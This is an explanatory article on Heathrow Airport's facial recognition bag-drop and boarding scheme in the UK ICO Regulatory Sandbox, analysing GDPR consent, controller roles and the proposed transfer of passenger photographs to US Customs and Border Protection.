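# Heathrow Airport's facial recognition project in the UK ICO Regulatory Sandbox

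## Heathrow's plan and its entry into the sandbox, 2018 to 2019

The Automated Passenger Journey (APJ) was Heathrow Airport's plan to let departing passengers prove their identity with their face. Cameras at the self-service bag drops and boarding gates would replace passport checks by airline staff. From July 2019 to March 2020, Heathrow worked on the plan in the Regulatory Sandbox run by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. In the sandbox, organisations develop products that use personal data while the ICO advises them on the law. The ICO's exit report, *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020), is the main public record of the project.

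Heathrow wanted to automate the identity check that airline staff in the terminal made by hand before each passenger could use a bag drop. It was installing self-service bag drops and self-boarding gates, but the ICO wrote that queues often formed at the manual check and that the machines beyond it were underused. The check was still needed in some form because it confirmed the passport details that passengers had given their airlines, and because airports and airlines relied on it for their own authorisation checks.

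### The announcement of October 2018

Heathrow (2018) made the plan public on 18 October 2018. It described a £50 million project that would bring facial recognition to check-in, bag drops, security lanes and boarding gates, with a full rollout from the summer of 2019. The average passenger's journey through the airport could become up to a third shorter, and in the long run people would be able to walk from the entrance to the aircraft "without breaking their stride". With more than 78 million passengers a year and over 80 airlines, Heathrow expected to have the largest deployment of biometric products in the world. (Biometric technology recognises people by bodily features such as the face or fingerprints.)

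Heathrow presented the service as a choice, but its announcement contained little evidence. Passengers had tried the services during 2018 and their feedback was "tremendously positive", but Heathrow didn't give the number of participants, an error rate or a measured time saving. Its only figure on public opinion came from research by the airline trade body IATA, which found that 64% of passengers would share biometric data in exchange for a better journey. At an airport of Heathrow's size, the remaining third or so who had not said they would is a large group.

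Four days later Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, responded to the plan. Carlo compared face data with fingerprints and DNA, and said that passengers deserved to know "who processes our face IDs, where they are stored" and who might receive them (Big Brother Watch, *Heathrow is rolling out a facial recognition system*, 2018).

In the Daily Express' *Heathrow launches airport-wide facial recognition tech*, a Heathrow spokeswoman responded to privacy concerns by saying that the airport would ask only for information passengers already shared when travelling, and would match their image only to the one on the passport's chip. She said a secure cloud service would hold the information for no longer than necessary. This partly answered Carlo's question about storage, but she gave no retention period and named no company that would handle the data. The supplier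 was the identity technology firm Yoti. Biometric Update's *Yoti revealed as facial recognition provider for Heathrow curb to gate deployment* noted that Heathrow's own announcement had left it out. The claim that passengers would share nothing new is also hard to reconcile with the design Heathrow later showed the ICO, which involved new photographs taken at the airport and a mathematical description of each face. Passengers don't supply either when they show a passport to an airline agent.

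Biometric Update's *Heathrow curb-to-gate biometrics said to be world's biggest single deployment* reported in April 2019 that the launch was still due that summer, although not every passenger would have the option at once. A parliamentary question the following month asked who was responsible for making sure the technology worked, and against what standards. Parallel Parliament's *Heathrow Airport* (2019) reproduces the Department for Transport's reply, which said that Heathrow had taken "a commercial decision" and that the government did not require facial recognition for security checks. The department added that no regulations or standards for the technology existed, but that airports did have to obey data protection law. On that account, data protection law, the ICO's field, was the main public constraint on the scheme.

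### How the matching would work

Facial recognition software computes a template, a numerical description of the face, from each image and measures how similar two templates are. The ICO's guidance, *Biometric recognition*, distinguishes identification, which compares one person with many others to find out who they are, from verification, which compares one person with a single stored record to check whether they are who they claim to be. Heathrow's scheme centred on verification, which it would carry out twice.

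At the bag drop, a machine would collect the passenger's explicit consent and then take a live picture, which Heathrow called the "on the day image". The software would make one template from this picture and another from the photograph on the passport's chip. If the two matched, the system would treat the passenger's identity as confirmed and enrol them in the scheme. At the boarding gate, a second camera would take a new picture, and the software would compare its template with the one from the bag drop. A match would show that the person boarding was the person who had checked in the bag. If the airline had agreed to this procedure, the passenger would not have to show their passport again.

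The system therefore uses the passport photograph only once. The gate camera can confirm that the same person has returned, but only the first match checks whether that person is the passport's rightful holder. An impostor wrongly accepted at the bag drop would also pass the gate, because his face would match his own earlier template. The design also required Heathrow to keep each template at least until boarding. Passengers with only hand luggage would have needed another place to enrol, because enrolment took place at the bag drop.

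The scheme in the sandbox was somewhat narrower than the one announced. By July 2019 the project description no longer included security lanes, and the exit report concentrates on bag drops and gates. For flights to the United States, Heathrow also wanted to explore checking the bag-drop image against a US government database.

### The compulsory check on UK and Ireland flights

Some passengers at Heathrow already had to have their faces scanned for a different reason, to close a gap in border control. At several British airports, domestic and international passengers wait in a common departure lounge. GIT Security's *Heathrow plans to install facial recognition scanners* gives the example of a passenger who arrives from Miami, obtains a domestic ticket from someone else in the lounge and flies on to Glasgow. Domestic arrivals do not pass an immigration desk, so this passenger would enter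 the country unchecked.

The remedy is to link a face to each domestic boarding pass when its holder enters the lounge, and to check the face again when someone uses that pass to leave. BAA, which then operated Heathrow, first planned to do this by taking four fingerprints and a photograph from passengers at the new Terminal 5, due to open in March 2008. The campaign group Privacy International complained to the ICO that the plan was disproportionate and that its real motive was commercial, since a shared lounge brings domestic passengers into the same shops as everyone else. BAA replied that the government had required the measure, which the Home Office denied, according to EDRi's *Information Commissioner warns against fingerprinting at new UK terminal* (2008). David Smith, the deputy commissioner, questioned why Heathrow needed fingerprints when photographs were less intrusive. SCL's *Terminal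 5 and Data Protection* (2008) reports that BAA postponed the fingerprinting and opened the terminal with photographic checks.

Automated face matching followed in 2011. Jacques (2011), in *Facial recognition scanners to be introduced at Heathrow*, reported that BAA would enrol travellers' faces at the entrance to the shared lounges of Terminals 1 and 5, link them to their boarding passes and verify them before boarding.

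British Airways then used the same pattern to speed up boarding. In 2017 it introduced gates at Terminal 5 that compared a domestic passenger's face with a scan from the security area, so the passenger could board without showing documents to staff. The airline started with three gates and planned another 33, according to Biometric Update's *British Airways introduces facial recognition border control gates at Heathrow airport*. Travolution's *British Airways introduces self-service boarding gates at Heathrow* reported that about 4,000 people had taken part in a trial the previous June. Travel Weekly's *BA moves towards biometric boarding on international flights at Heathrow* later reported that more than three million passengers had boarded this way, and that the airline called the gates a first step towards international use. By the time Heathrow announced its own project, face matching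 at a departure gate was routine on domestic flights. The APJ added the link to the passport chip and extended face matching to passengers whom no border rule required to take part.

The domestic check gets its legal force from Schedule 2 of the *Immigration Act 1971*. Paragraph 26(3) lets the Home Secretary send the managers of a port or airport a written notice that designates "control areas" and sets conditions for them. The managers must take all reasonable steps to ensure that people follow those conditions. For years the Home Office did not publish the notices. In January 2024 Big Brother Watch requested those that concerned facial recognition, later limiting its request to Gatwick and Manchester. The Home Office refused, arguing that disclosure would help people evade immigration control. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) found no credible evidence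 of such harm and ordered the release.

The contents of the notices became public in March 2025. According to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office, police body resist biometrics transparency*, they required airports to photograph domestic passengers entering and leaving the lounge, and the Gatwick notice specified "biometric systems" to compare the photographs. The rules are understood to cover every airport with a common lounge, including Heathrow. Big Brother Watch called them the first case of mandatory facial recognition in Britain, while the Home Office said they stopped passengers from bypassing the border. The public had not previously seen the text of the notices, but some coverage overstated the secrecy by describing the checks themselves as secret. The ICO had observed in its decision that Heathrow and Gatwick already described the checks on their websites, and the press had written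 about Heathrow's since 2008.

In its exit report, the ICO traced Heathrow's own duty to a 2009 amendment to the 1971 Act. The notes to the official text of paragraph 26 list no amendment from that year, so the ICO may have been referring to a notice under that paragraph rather than a change to the Act.

For passengers, the practical difference between the two systems is what happens if they refuse. Heathrow says on its page *Flying within the UK and Ireland* that it takes one image at security and another before the gate, that it uses them only for border security, and that passengers who refuse "will not be able to board their flight". London Gatwick's *Biometric ID* (2024) calls its equivalent a "no fly" policy. The APJ was meant to be optional and for convenience, but Heathrow hoped for a time that the border duty could justify scanning all passengers without their consent, an idea the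 ICO rejected.

### The data protection terms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governed the project. This EU regulation applied in the UK from 25 May 2018 and remains in British law as the UK GDPR. It covers any use of personal data, which it calls "processing", and gives organisations duties according to their role.

The ICO's *A guide to controllers and processors* defines a controller as an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Organisations that make those decisions together are joint controllers, and a processor acts only on a controller's instructions. These definitions were difficult to apply at Heathrow because the airport would own the project, the airlines had the contracts with passengers and the legal duty to verify their identity, and a technology company would supply the facial matching. How the three divided these roles would determine which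 organisation received a passenger's complaint.

Every use of personal data also needs a lawful basis, one of the grounds in Article 6. Three of these matter here:

- the person's consent
- a legal obligation on the controller
- the controller's "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against those of the person

Article 9 prohibits the use of specially sensitive data, including biometric data for uniquely identifying someone, unless one of its own conditions applies. A face-matching scheme must therefore satisfy Article 9 as well as Article 6. In later guidance, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the ICO held that the stricter rules apply to biometric recognition from the moment an organisation collects the data, before it has compared anything.

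One of the Article 9 conditions is explicit consent, which a person must give in an express statement, not just imply by their behaviour. Consent must also be freely given, which is difficult to ensure at an airport. Beverley Whittaker, a solicitor who commented for SCL on the 2008 fingerprint plan, doubted whether passengers could consent freely when their only alternative was not to use Terminal 5. By the same reasoning, consent would be a weak basis for the APJ if passengers who refused would miss their flight, or perhaps even if they would only face a very long queue.

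The general principles of Article 5 underlie these rules, and two of them are directly relevant to a system that photographs travellers. Data minimisation limits an organisation to the data it needs for its purpose, and storage limitation forbids it to keep data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires.

### Selection and the four objectives

The ICO began consulting on a sandbox in autumn 2018 and opened it to applications in March 2019. Applicants had to show that their product used personal data innovatively, would benefit the public, and raised a question in a difficult or "grey" area of the law. The service was free. Participants remained responsible for their own compliance but could draw on informal advice, which the ICO calls "steers". They would also receive "some comfort from enforcement action", according to National Technology News' *ICO selects 10 data projects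 for sandbox*.

The ICO selected ten projects, including Heathrow's. It reported 64 applications when it announced the selection in July 2019, but 65 in its *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021). The other participants included NHS Digital, the Greater London Authority and Onfido, a company that wanted to study bias in remote identity checks. The ICO and the participants agreed to say nothing more about the individual projects at that stage, so the details of Heathrow's design became public only with the exit report.

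Heathrow's participation began on 1 July 2019. A senior case officer from the ICO visited its offices on 31 July to work out what the project should cover, and the two sides settled on four objectives:

1. Establish which of the airport, the airlines and the technology provider would be a controller, joint controller or processor of the face data.
2. Determine which provisions of data protection law applied to the capture and management of that data, and find procedures that would meet them for passengers with whom Heathrow had no direct relationship.
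3. Design a way of informing passengers well enough for them to make a real choice and give valid explicit consent, while still meeting Heathrow's operational requirements.
4. Test the method on passengers in a live environment, ask them what they had understood, and improve it where necessary.

The third objective posed the hardest problem. Heathrow wanted the machines to save time, but reading an explanation and answering a question about it would use up some of the time saved. The fourth would have provided evidence on whether a faster method could still leave people properly informed. The first objective addressed Carlo's question from the previous autumn about who would process the data. Carlo had also asked where Heathrow would store the data, for how long, and what a passenger who declined would do instead, but none of the four objectives mentioned these points.

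Heathrow's data protection officer, Tom Stapleton, agreed the plan on 12 September 2019, and the ICO's sandbox advisory group approved it on 30 September. Heathrow had intended to start its rollout that summer.

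## The search for a legal ground, November 2019 to March 2020

Before Heathrow worked on how to ask passengers for consent, it looked for a lawful basis other than consent. The ICO's case officer first asked whether consent was the right basis at all, and Heathrow replied that it had already examined other options. One was Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR, which covers processing required by a legal obligation and would have let Heathrow scan every passenger without asking for consent.

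Heathrow was thinking of the obligation to carry out border checks on domestic passengers. It gave the ICO information about the 2009 amendment to the Immigration Act 1971 that, according to the ICO, made these checks compulsory. Heathrow wanted to know whether the same duty could justify processing the biometric data of everyone who entered a common departure lounge, and so serve as the legal ground for the APJ.

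### The ICO's answer on legal obligation

The ICO's steer, given verbally on 6 November 2019 and by email on 8 November, was that Heathrow could not rely on the amendment because the APJ went beyond the biometric processing that the amendment specifically required. The exit report's summary is less definite, calling Heathrow "unlikely" to be able to rely on it. The ICO suggested consent as the lawful basis and explicit consent as the Article 9 condition.

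The ICO did not list how the APJ exceeded the duty, but some ways are clear from what Heathrow tells passengers about the domestic check. That check applies to "each domestic passenger", and its purpose is border security. The APJ was meant for international passengers too, and was supposed to shorten queues and get more use out of the bag drops. It would also have enrolled passengers at the bag drop, before they reached the border check at the lounge entrance.

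Article 6(1)(c) also covers only an obligation that falls on the controller itself. The law requires the identity of passengers on international flights to be verified, but the ICO noted in a later steer that this duty rests with the airlines, so Heathrow could not rely on it. Even an airline would have struggled to use this ground, because it would have had to show that it needed face matching to perform a duty its staff already performed by looking at passports.

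Heathrow and the ICO both accepted that a similar amendment, or some other legislation, could one day give Heathrow a lawful basis under Article 6 for processing passengers' biometric data without their consent. Heathrow and its partner airlines would still have to find a condition under Article 9. The ICO suggested that the sandbox work could serve as evidence if the airport industry wanted to seek such legislation.

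Heathrow's *Security privacy notice*, updated in June 2026, suggests what that condition might be. Heathrow cites legal obligation, legitimate interests and "substantial public interest" for its security work, which includes biometric cameras and face recognition systems, but it does not match each ground to a type of data. Substantial public interest is one of the Article 9 conditions. Keeping people from evading security or border checks could plausibly meet it, but a faster bag drop seems much less likely to.

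### The missing 2009 amendment

The amendment is difficult to find. Paragraph 26(3) of Schedule 2 to the *Immigration Act 1971*, under which the Home Office issues written notices to airports, does not mention biometrics, and the last recorded change to paragraph 26 took effect in 2003. Paragraph 4 of the same schedule lets immigration officers and other designated people demand biometric information from a traveller they are examining, but it places no duty on airports.

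Parliament considered the *Borders, Citizenship and Immigration Bill* in 2009. Its immigration part has clauses on the Common Travel Area (the UK, Ireland, the Isle of Man and the Channel Islands), restrictions on studies, the fingerprinting of foreign criminals and detention at Scottish ports. None of the clause headings mentions departure lounges or face checks by airports.

A written notice from 2009 would fit the evidence better. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) states that the Home Secretary had issued notices under paragraph 26(3) "over a period of time". London Gatwick names one of these notices as the authority for its own face checks. Biometric Update dated the requirement to the last Labour government, which left office in 2010. Heathrow refers to "UK Border Force conditions", which is close to the wording of paragraph 26(3). However, the notices the Home Office had to release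 were addressed to Gatwick and Manchester. Without Heathrow's notice, nobody can confirm that it is what the ICO called the 2009 amendment.

If the duty came from a notice, the Home Secretary set its limits and could change them with another notice, without a bill in Parliament. A wider duty would then be easier to obtain than the ICO's references to legislative change suggest. But it would still have to be a condition for a control area under immigration law, and it is not obvious that a scheme to speed up bag drops for international passengers would qualify.

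### Two ways of asking for consent

With legal obligation ruled out, Heathrow had to ask passengers for their consent. The case officer arranged a design workshop on 11 December 2019, at which Heathrow presented the method it already planned to use. The passenger would see a full consent statement on a screen and press "yes" to agree to biometric processing. The system would then take the picture and make the template. Heathrow had no legal concerns about this method but feared that it would be poor service, mainly because of the time it would take.

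At the end of the workshop, Heathrow and the ICO agreed that the airport would outline a quicker alternative. The steps were as follows:

1. The passenger joins a queue that signs clearly mark as the one for APJ processing.
2. At the station, the passenger can read on a screen that scanning a boarding pass there will count as an express statement of explicit consent.
3. The passenger scans the boarding pass, and the system goes ahead without asking anything further.

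What the ICO called "layered" communication replaces both the consent statement and the "yes" button. It gives a little information at each stage, followed by an act.

Heathrow's main argument for this design was speed. The APJ was meant to remove a queue, and a screen of legal text at each machine could bring some of it back. The exit report contains no estimate of how long the "yes" screen would take, so the size of the delay is unknown. Heathrow also wanted to find out how broadly it could interpret a "recordable, unambiguous indication" of consent. A scan is recordable, since the system can log whose pass it read, where and when. Scanning a pass would also be a deliberate act, unlike walking past a camera that photographs everyone. Another possible argument is that people standing in a queue have more time to read a notice than people at a machine with a queue behind them.

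The ICO recognised in December that the method might conflict with its guidance on explicit consent. But it agreed that Heathrow could develop a plan to test the method with passengers, and said it might update the guidance if the test succeeded. This was a considerable concession, which an ordinary enquiry to the regulator, outside the sandbox, might not have produced.

Heathrow sent the ICO its outline of the boarding-pass process on 29 January 2020. The ICO replied on 7 February that the method was "still largely inadequate" and would not reach the threshold for consent in Article 7 of the GDPR, particularly as the consent had to be explicit. After considering this feedback, Heathrow told the ICO on 10 March that it would postpone further evaluation of the boarding pass as a form of consent. For the immediate future it would go ahead with the "yes" screen and keep exploring other solutions,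 including with the airlines. The ICO regarded the screen as acceptable but reminded Heathrow that it would need robust consent statements and would have to inform passengers properly before asking for their consent.

*ICO signals an extended runway for Heathrow's facial recognition plans* (2020), by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives a slightly different account of the outcome, in which Heathrow postponed the APJ itself to evaluate the consent process further and meanwhile relied on "existing procedures" in which passengers click "yes". According to the exit report, however, Heathrow postponed the evaluation and intended to proceed with the project. The "yes" screen was already planned, but nothing in the exit report indicates that passengers were using it yet.

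### Why a clear act may fall short of an express statement

The ICO's *What is valid consent?* quotes Article 4(11) of the GDPR, which requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and given "by a statement or by a clear affirmative action". Under Article 7, the controller must also be able to show that the person consented, make the request prominent and clear, and let people withdraw easily. Special rules apply if a service depends on consent to processing that the service does not need.

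Of the requirements for consent, the boarding-pass method best meets the one for an affirmative action. The ICO accepts that people can sometimes consent by what they do, especially in informal situations offline. Its example is a customer who drops a business card into a prize-draw box in a coffee shop, and so agrees to the use of their name and number for the draw. But the ICO confines such consent to what is "obvious and necessary", which weakens Heathrow's case. There is only one likely reason to put a card in a prize-draw box, whereas a passenger who scans a boarding pass at a bag drop normally wants to check in a bag, and would do the same whether they had missed the sign or had read it and agreed. The choice of queue is some further evidence of agreement, but people also join a queue because it is short or because their family is already in it.

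This method also makes it harder to inform the passenger. The ICO says a request for consent must cover the controller's identity, the purposes, the processing activities and the right to withdraw, and must name any other controller that will rely on the consent. It recommends "user-friendly layered information" and warns against electronic requests that disrupt people unnecessarily, but adds that some disruption may be necessary for valid consent.

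Naming the data controllers before passengers consent, however, is harder in Heathrow's second design. The ICO thought that Heathrow would probably share responsibility for the data with each passenger's airline. A machine that serves several airlines may not identify the right one until it reads the boarding pass, and in the second design the passenger consents at that same moment. The sign would therefore have to list every participating airline. In the first design, the passenger could scan the pass, read a statement naming the right airline, and then respond to it.

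The two methods differ less than they seem to in how well they meet the duty to demonstrate consent. A log of boarding-pass scans proves that the machine read certain passes, but not that their holders noticed the sign, and a log of "yes" presses doesn't prove that anyone read the statement. The button does have an advantage, because its only use is to respond to the statement above it, and the record can include the exact wording. The exit report does not describe, for either method, how passengers could withdraw consent between the bag drop and the gate.

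If Heathrow had solved all of this with signs that no passenger could misunderstand, the scan might have been valid ordinary consent. Article 9 would still have required explicit consent, which the GDPR does not define. Article 4(11) allows people to consent by a statement or an affirmative action, and the ICO concludes that only a statement can be explicit. A person must therefore confirm their consent in words, and consent inferred from their actions is not explicit, "however obvious it might be that they consent".

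Heathrow tried to make an action count as a statement by announcing in advance, on a sign, that it would. On the ICO's reading this cannot work, because the only words are Heathrow's and the passenger never affirms them.

A fair objection to this distinction is that pressing "yes" is also an action, and the passenger does not write the consent statement on the screen. The ICO allows the controller to write the statement, as long as the individual can clearly indicate agreement to it, for example with a signature or a tick. It is still fair to ask why pressing a button should count as consent in words when scanning a boarding pass does not.

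The ICO distinguishes implied from explicit consent with an example of two beauty spas. The first spa's form has an optional space for details of skin conditions and a note that the spa will use them to recommend products. A customer who fills in the space has probably agreed to that use by a clear affirmative act, but the ICO considers this "arguably still implied consent". The second spa's form adds the sentence "I consent to you using this information to recommend appropriate beauty products" and a box, and a customer who ticks the box has consented explicitly. The first spa has to infer consent from the customer's description of her skin, while the second asks for it directly. Heathrow's boarding-pass scan resembles the first form, and its "yes" button resembles the second.

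An even closer parallel appears in *"I do" [tick]*, an article on the ICO's early GDPR guidance by BIMA, a British trade body for the digital industry. By the article's account of the guidance, a sentence such as "By entering your email address you agree" to marketing does not produce explicit consent, because the person acts without making a clear statement. Heathrow's sign was nearly the same, with a boarding pass in place of the email address.

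The ICO had already set out this standard in draft guidance in March 2017, writing that explicit consent "requires a very clear and specific statement of consent" (ICO, 2017). Out-Law, the news service of Pinsent Masons, reported the publication of the final guidance before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, so Heathrow could have read it well before the sandbox opened. The ICO still used the same sentence in its short guide to consent in July 2025.

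The law on consent has developed since then. In April 2026, the Court of Appeal clarified how to judge ordinary consent in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*. A man with a gambling problem had sued the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming over its cookies, its use of his data and its marketing. The High Court had found his consent invalid, partly because of his state of mind, but the Court of Appeal disagreed and held that the test is objective. A controller must prove that the person's statement or action signified agreement and that it was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, but need not prove what the person was actually thinking. In July 2026, the ICO's *Consent* page carried a warning that the guidance was under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act. GDPR Local's *What Is Valid Consent Under GDPR Requirements and Latest Updates* reports that the ICO revised its consent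 guidance in August 2026 in response to the judgment.

The ruling would help Heathrow a little if the airport proposed the boarding-pass method today. Heathrow would not have to show that a particular passenger had taken in the sign, only that the sign and the scan together amounted to informed and unambiguous agreement. But the Court of Appeal's summary of its decision does not cover explicit consent, and even under an objective test, scanning a boarding pass would still be an action rather than a statement.

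### The passenger test that never took place

The boarding-pass method depended more than the "yes" screen did on the live passenger test in Heathrow's sandbox plan, because the ICO had said it might change its guidance, but only if the test succeeded. The test never took place. After the ICO gave feedback on the January 2020 outline, neither side pursued a more detailed plan.

The ICO's two descriptions of the result are hard to reconcile. In the summary of the exit report, it states that it and Heathrow agreed that consent through layered affirmative actions "would not be compliant". Near the end, in a footnote to a passage about consent statements, it adds that it "is not in a position to make a determination" about other ways of collecting explicit consent, because nobody had tested them. The boarding-pass scan is the only other way the report describes, so the footnote seems to leave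 undecided a method that the summary rejects.

The ICO probably rejected the process in Heathrow's outline but left room for a better version. The phrase "largely inadequate" suggests this, as does Heathrow's decision to postpone its evaluation instead of abandoning the idea. If so, the summary is too sweeping, since it appears to rule out the whole approach based on one outline. The two passages would also be consistent if the footnote referred to methods nobody had yet proposed, but then the footnote would add little information.

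Even on this reading, it is unclear what a test could have achieved. By observing and questioning passengers, Heathrow could have learned whether they noticed the signs, understood them and knew that they had a choice, all of which bears on whether consent is informed and unambiguous. But whether a scan counts as a statement is a question of law, and under the ICO's guidance it would not have counted even if every passenger had understood perfectly. The test could have made a difference only if the ICO was prepared to reconsider that rule. In December the ICO had said that it might, but in its February feedback, at least as the exit report summarises it, it assessed the outline against the existing threshold and did not return to the possibility of changing the guidance.

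A live test would also have involved processing real faces, and if a scan was not valid consent, Heathrow would have had no Article 9 condition for doing so. Heathrow could have avoided this problem by recruiting volunteers who first agreed to a full consent statement, but having just read that statement, they would have been poor subjects for testing whether a sign is enough. A mock-up with no working camera would have been safer and could still have shown how many people read the sign. The exit report does not mention either option.

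The "yes" screen was also untested. The ICO accepted it from a description, having earlier rejected the boarding-pass scan from an outline. When Heathrow left the sandbox on 11 March 2020, the day after it announced the postponement, the sandbox had produced no evidence of how much time the screen would add to a bag drop or how many passengers would press "yes" without reading it.

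## The exit report of 2020 and its conclusions

Heathrow and the ICO agreed on 11 March 2020 to end Heathrow's participation in the sandbox. The ICO dated its exit report June 2020 and published it on 23 July, alongside a report on Jisc, a non-profit that serves universities and colleges. They were the first two reports from the pilot, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *UK ICO Publishes First Two Reports from its Data Protection Sandbox*. The ICO gives Heathrow's exit date as July 2020 in its list of past participants, apparently based on when the report was published.

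The delay affected the part of the report about sending passengers' photographs to the United States. The ICO had emailed Heathrow its advice on this on 11 March. On 16 July, a week before publication, the EU's highest court struck down a major arrangement for sending personal data to American companies. The report does not mention the ruling.

### Responsibility for the face data

The ICO studied a map of the APJ's data flows and gave Heathrow its view of the roles on 7 February 2020, the day it also rejected the boarding-pass method of consent. It thought Heathrow would probably be a joint controller with each of its partner airlines, for four reasons:

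- Heathrow and the airlines were deciding together to introduce face matching in the terminal.
- Heathrow determined how the matching would take place.
- Heathrow had its own business interest in the project, which would get more use out of its equipment.
- Heathrow appeared to be choosing the lawful basis and the Article 9 condition.

The first three reasons make it hard to argue that Heathrow would merely run machines for the airlines. The fourth is weaker, because choosing a lawful basis is a duty of controllers rather than a test of whether an organisation is one. Heathrow was also making that choice in a sandbox that no airline had joined. The ICO remarked that airlines have the legal duty to verify passengers' identities, which helps to explain why they would share responsibility.

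The ICO left the final allocation of roles to the companies but told Heathrow to set them out in a contract or in a document such as its Conditions of Use, the terms on which airlines use the airport. It envisaged a separate joint controllership with each airline. With more than 80 airlines at Heathrow, common terms would be much easier to manage than individual agreements. Article 26 of the GDPR lets people exercise their rights against any joint controller, whatever the controllers have agreed, so a passenger could ask either Heathrow or the airline to delete a template.

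The first sandbox objective also covered the technology provider, but the ICO did not assign the provider a role in its conclusions. A provider that only ran the software would probably be a processor, but one that also used passengers' images to improve its own product would be a controller for that use.

### The proposal to check passengers against a US database

For flights to the United States, Heathrow wanted to let airlines use the Traveler Verification Service (TVS), the face-matching system of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). As the ICO understood the proposal, it would work as follows:

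1. The bag-drop camera takes the passenger's "on the day image", as it does for the APJ.
2. Heathrow sends that image directly to TVS in the United States.
3. TVS makes a template from the image and compares it with a gallery of photographs.
4. A match confirms the passenger's identity and the passport details they gave the airline. If there is no match, an automated or manual passport check takes place instead.

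The ICO described the gallery as images of people who had previously entered the United States. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Traveler Verification Service* (2018) explains that where CBP has a passenger list, it builds a gallery for that flight or voyage, using photographs from earlier border inspections, US passports, visas and other encounters with the department. TVS therefore searches for one face among the people expected on board, whereas Heathrow's bag-drop check compares one face with one passport. According to the assessment, TVS templates work only with the algorithm of the vendor that made them, which helps to explain why Heathrow would send a photograph and not its own template.

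The check would not benefit first-time visitors travelling under the Visa Waiver Program, which lets citizens of participating countries, including the UK, make short visits without a visa. CBP has no photograph of these passengers, so they would fail to match and have to show a passport, but Heathrow would already have sent their photographs. Those photographs could still be useful to CBP. The Department of Homeland Security wrote that CBP was developing programmes in which foreign partners would photograph travellers at the airport of origin, so that CBP could recognise first-time visitors when they landed.

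The ICO assumed that the airlines would be the controllers for the TVS check, and thought Heathrow would probably be a processor because it would be providing a service on their instructions. The ICO did not consider CBP's role. On this view, Heathrow would be a joint controller when the software compared a passenger's photograph with the passport, and a processor when it sent the same photograph to CBP.

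U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) later began testing much the same use of its Traveler Verification Service (TVS). US rules require airlines to compare each passenger's travel document with the passenger list and to verify that the passenger is its rightful holder. Under a voluntary test that began in February 2023, a TVS match fulfils both duties, according to CBP's *Facial Comparison for APIS Compliance Test* (2025), which extended the test to February 2027. If a passenger opts out or the match fails, airline staff check the documents by hand. Even after a successful match, the airline must make sure that the passenger is carrying a valid passport.

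### The legal basis for the check and the status of a photograph

For the APJ, the ICO had suggested consent as the lawful basis. For the TVS check, it thought the controller could rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), provided it first weighed those interests against the passenger's and recorded the assessment. The ICO called the argument for legitimate interests "robust" in its summary but only "reasonable" in the body of the report.

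The airlines have an obvious interest in meeting US entry rules, but they could not treat those rules as a legal obligation under Article 6 of the GDPR, because Article 6(3) recognised only obligations under EU or national law. To rely on legitimate interests instead, an airline would have to show that the processing was necessary, and so that the gain in speed or accuracy over a passport check justified sending a photograph to a foreign government.

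Legitimate interests would not be enough if Article 9 also applied, and the ICO did not decide whether it did. It said there were "complicated questions" about when a digital image becomes biometric data. The GDPR's definition of biometric data requires "specific technical processing", which an ordinary photograph has not undergone. On a narrow reading, the photograph Heathrow sent would become biometric data only when TVS made a template from it. On a wider reading, Article 9 should apply from the start because the purpose of the transfer is to identify someone by their face.

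The wider reading is more persuasive here because the sender knows exactly what the recipient will do with the image, and the APJ software would already have made a template from the same picture at the bag drop. The ICO's later guidance on biometric recognition, which applies the stricter rules from the moment of collection, also supports this reading. If Article 9 applies, the airline would probably need the passenger's explicit consent to the check, and relying on legitimate interests under Article 6 would have little benefit.

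### Consent to the transfer

Sending personal data abroad requires a further justification. Under the GDPR, an organisation may send data to a country whose protection the authorities have found adequate, or use "appropriate safeguards" such as standard contract clauses. Article 49 provides exceptions, called derogations, for cases where neither is available. One is the person's explicit consent to the transfer after learning of its risks.

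The ICO advised that explicit consent collected by Heathrow would probably be valid for this purpose, as long as passengers had "a sufficient opt out opportunity" while still in the UK. The wording is awkward, since explicit consent means opting in. CBP's own test depends on signs telling travellers that they may decline, which would not be enough under Article 49, so Heathrow would have to ask each passenger.

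Regulators had already set demanding conditions for such consent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in its *Guidelines 2/2018 on derogations of Article 49 under Regulation 2016/679* (2018) that organisations should first look to an adequacy decision or appropriate safeguards, and that the derogations must not become the rule. For the consent derogation to apply, a person must agree to the particular transfer or set of transfers after being told who will receive the data, in which country, and what protection may be missing there, such as an independent regulator or enforceable rights.

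This would have added more text at the bag drop, where Heathrow was already worried about delay. A passenger to New York would have had to agree to the face matching and, separately, to the transfer, after reading about the risks. Heathrow could have shown the second statement only to passengers on US flights, but they would still have needed time to read it.

The frequency of the transfers is a more serious problem. The European Data Protection Board regards regular transfers within a stable relationship as systematic rather than occasional, which would include daily transfers of photographs from Heathrow to CBP. The GDPR expressly limits some derogations to occasional transfers, but not the one for consent. The Board still insisted that every derogation must remain an exception, and warned that consent may not be "a feasible long term solution", partly because people can withdraw it at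 any time. The ICO's advice is therefore easier to defend for a trial than for a permanent service on every US flight.

The July 2020 judgment, known as *Schrems II* after the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, did not remove this route. In it, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2020) declared invalid Privacy Shield, which had allowed American companies to receive European data if they signed up to a set of privacy principles. The Court found that US surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no rights enforceable in court against the American authorities. EU law still applied in Britain during the Brexit transition, so the judgment applied there too.

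Slaughter and May called the transfer issue "particularly pertinent" in light of the ruling, but the ruling had little direct effect on Heathrow's proposal. As a government agency, CBP could not have joined Privacy Shield. The judgment also concerned intelligence agencies' access to data sent to businesses, whereas Heathrow would have sent the photographs directly to CBP. The indirect effect was larger because the Court's standard also applied to contract clauses and other safeguards. These became harder to use for US transfers, so the proposal relied more heavily on consent.

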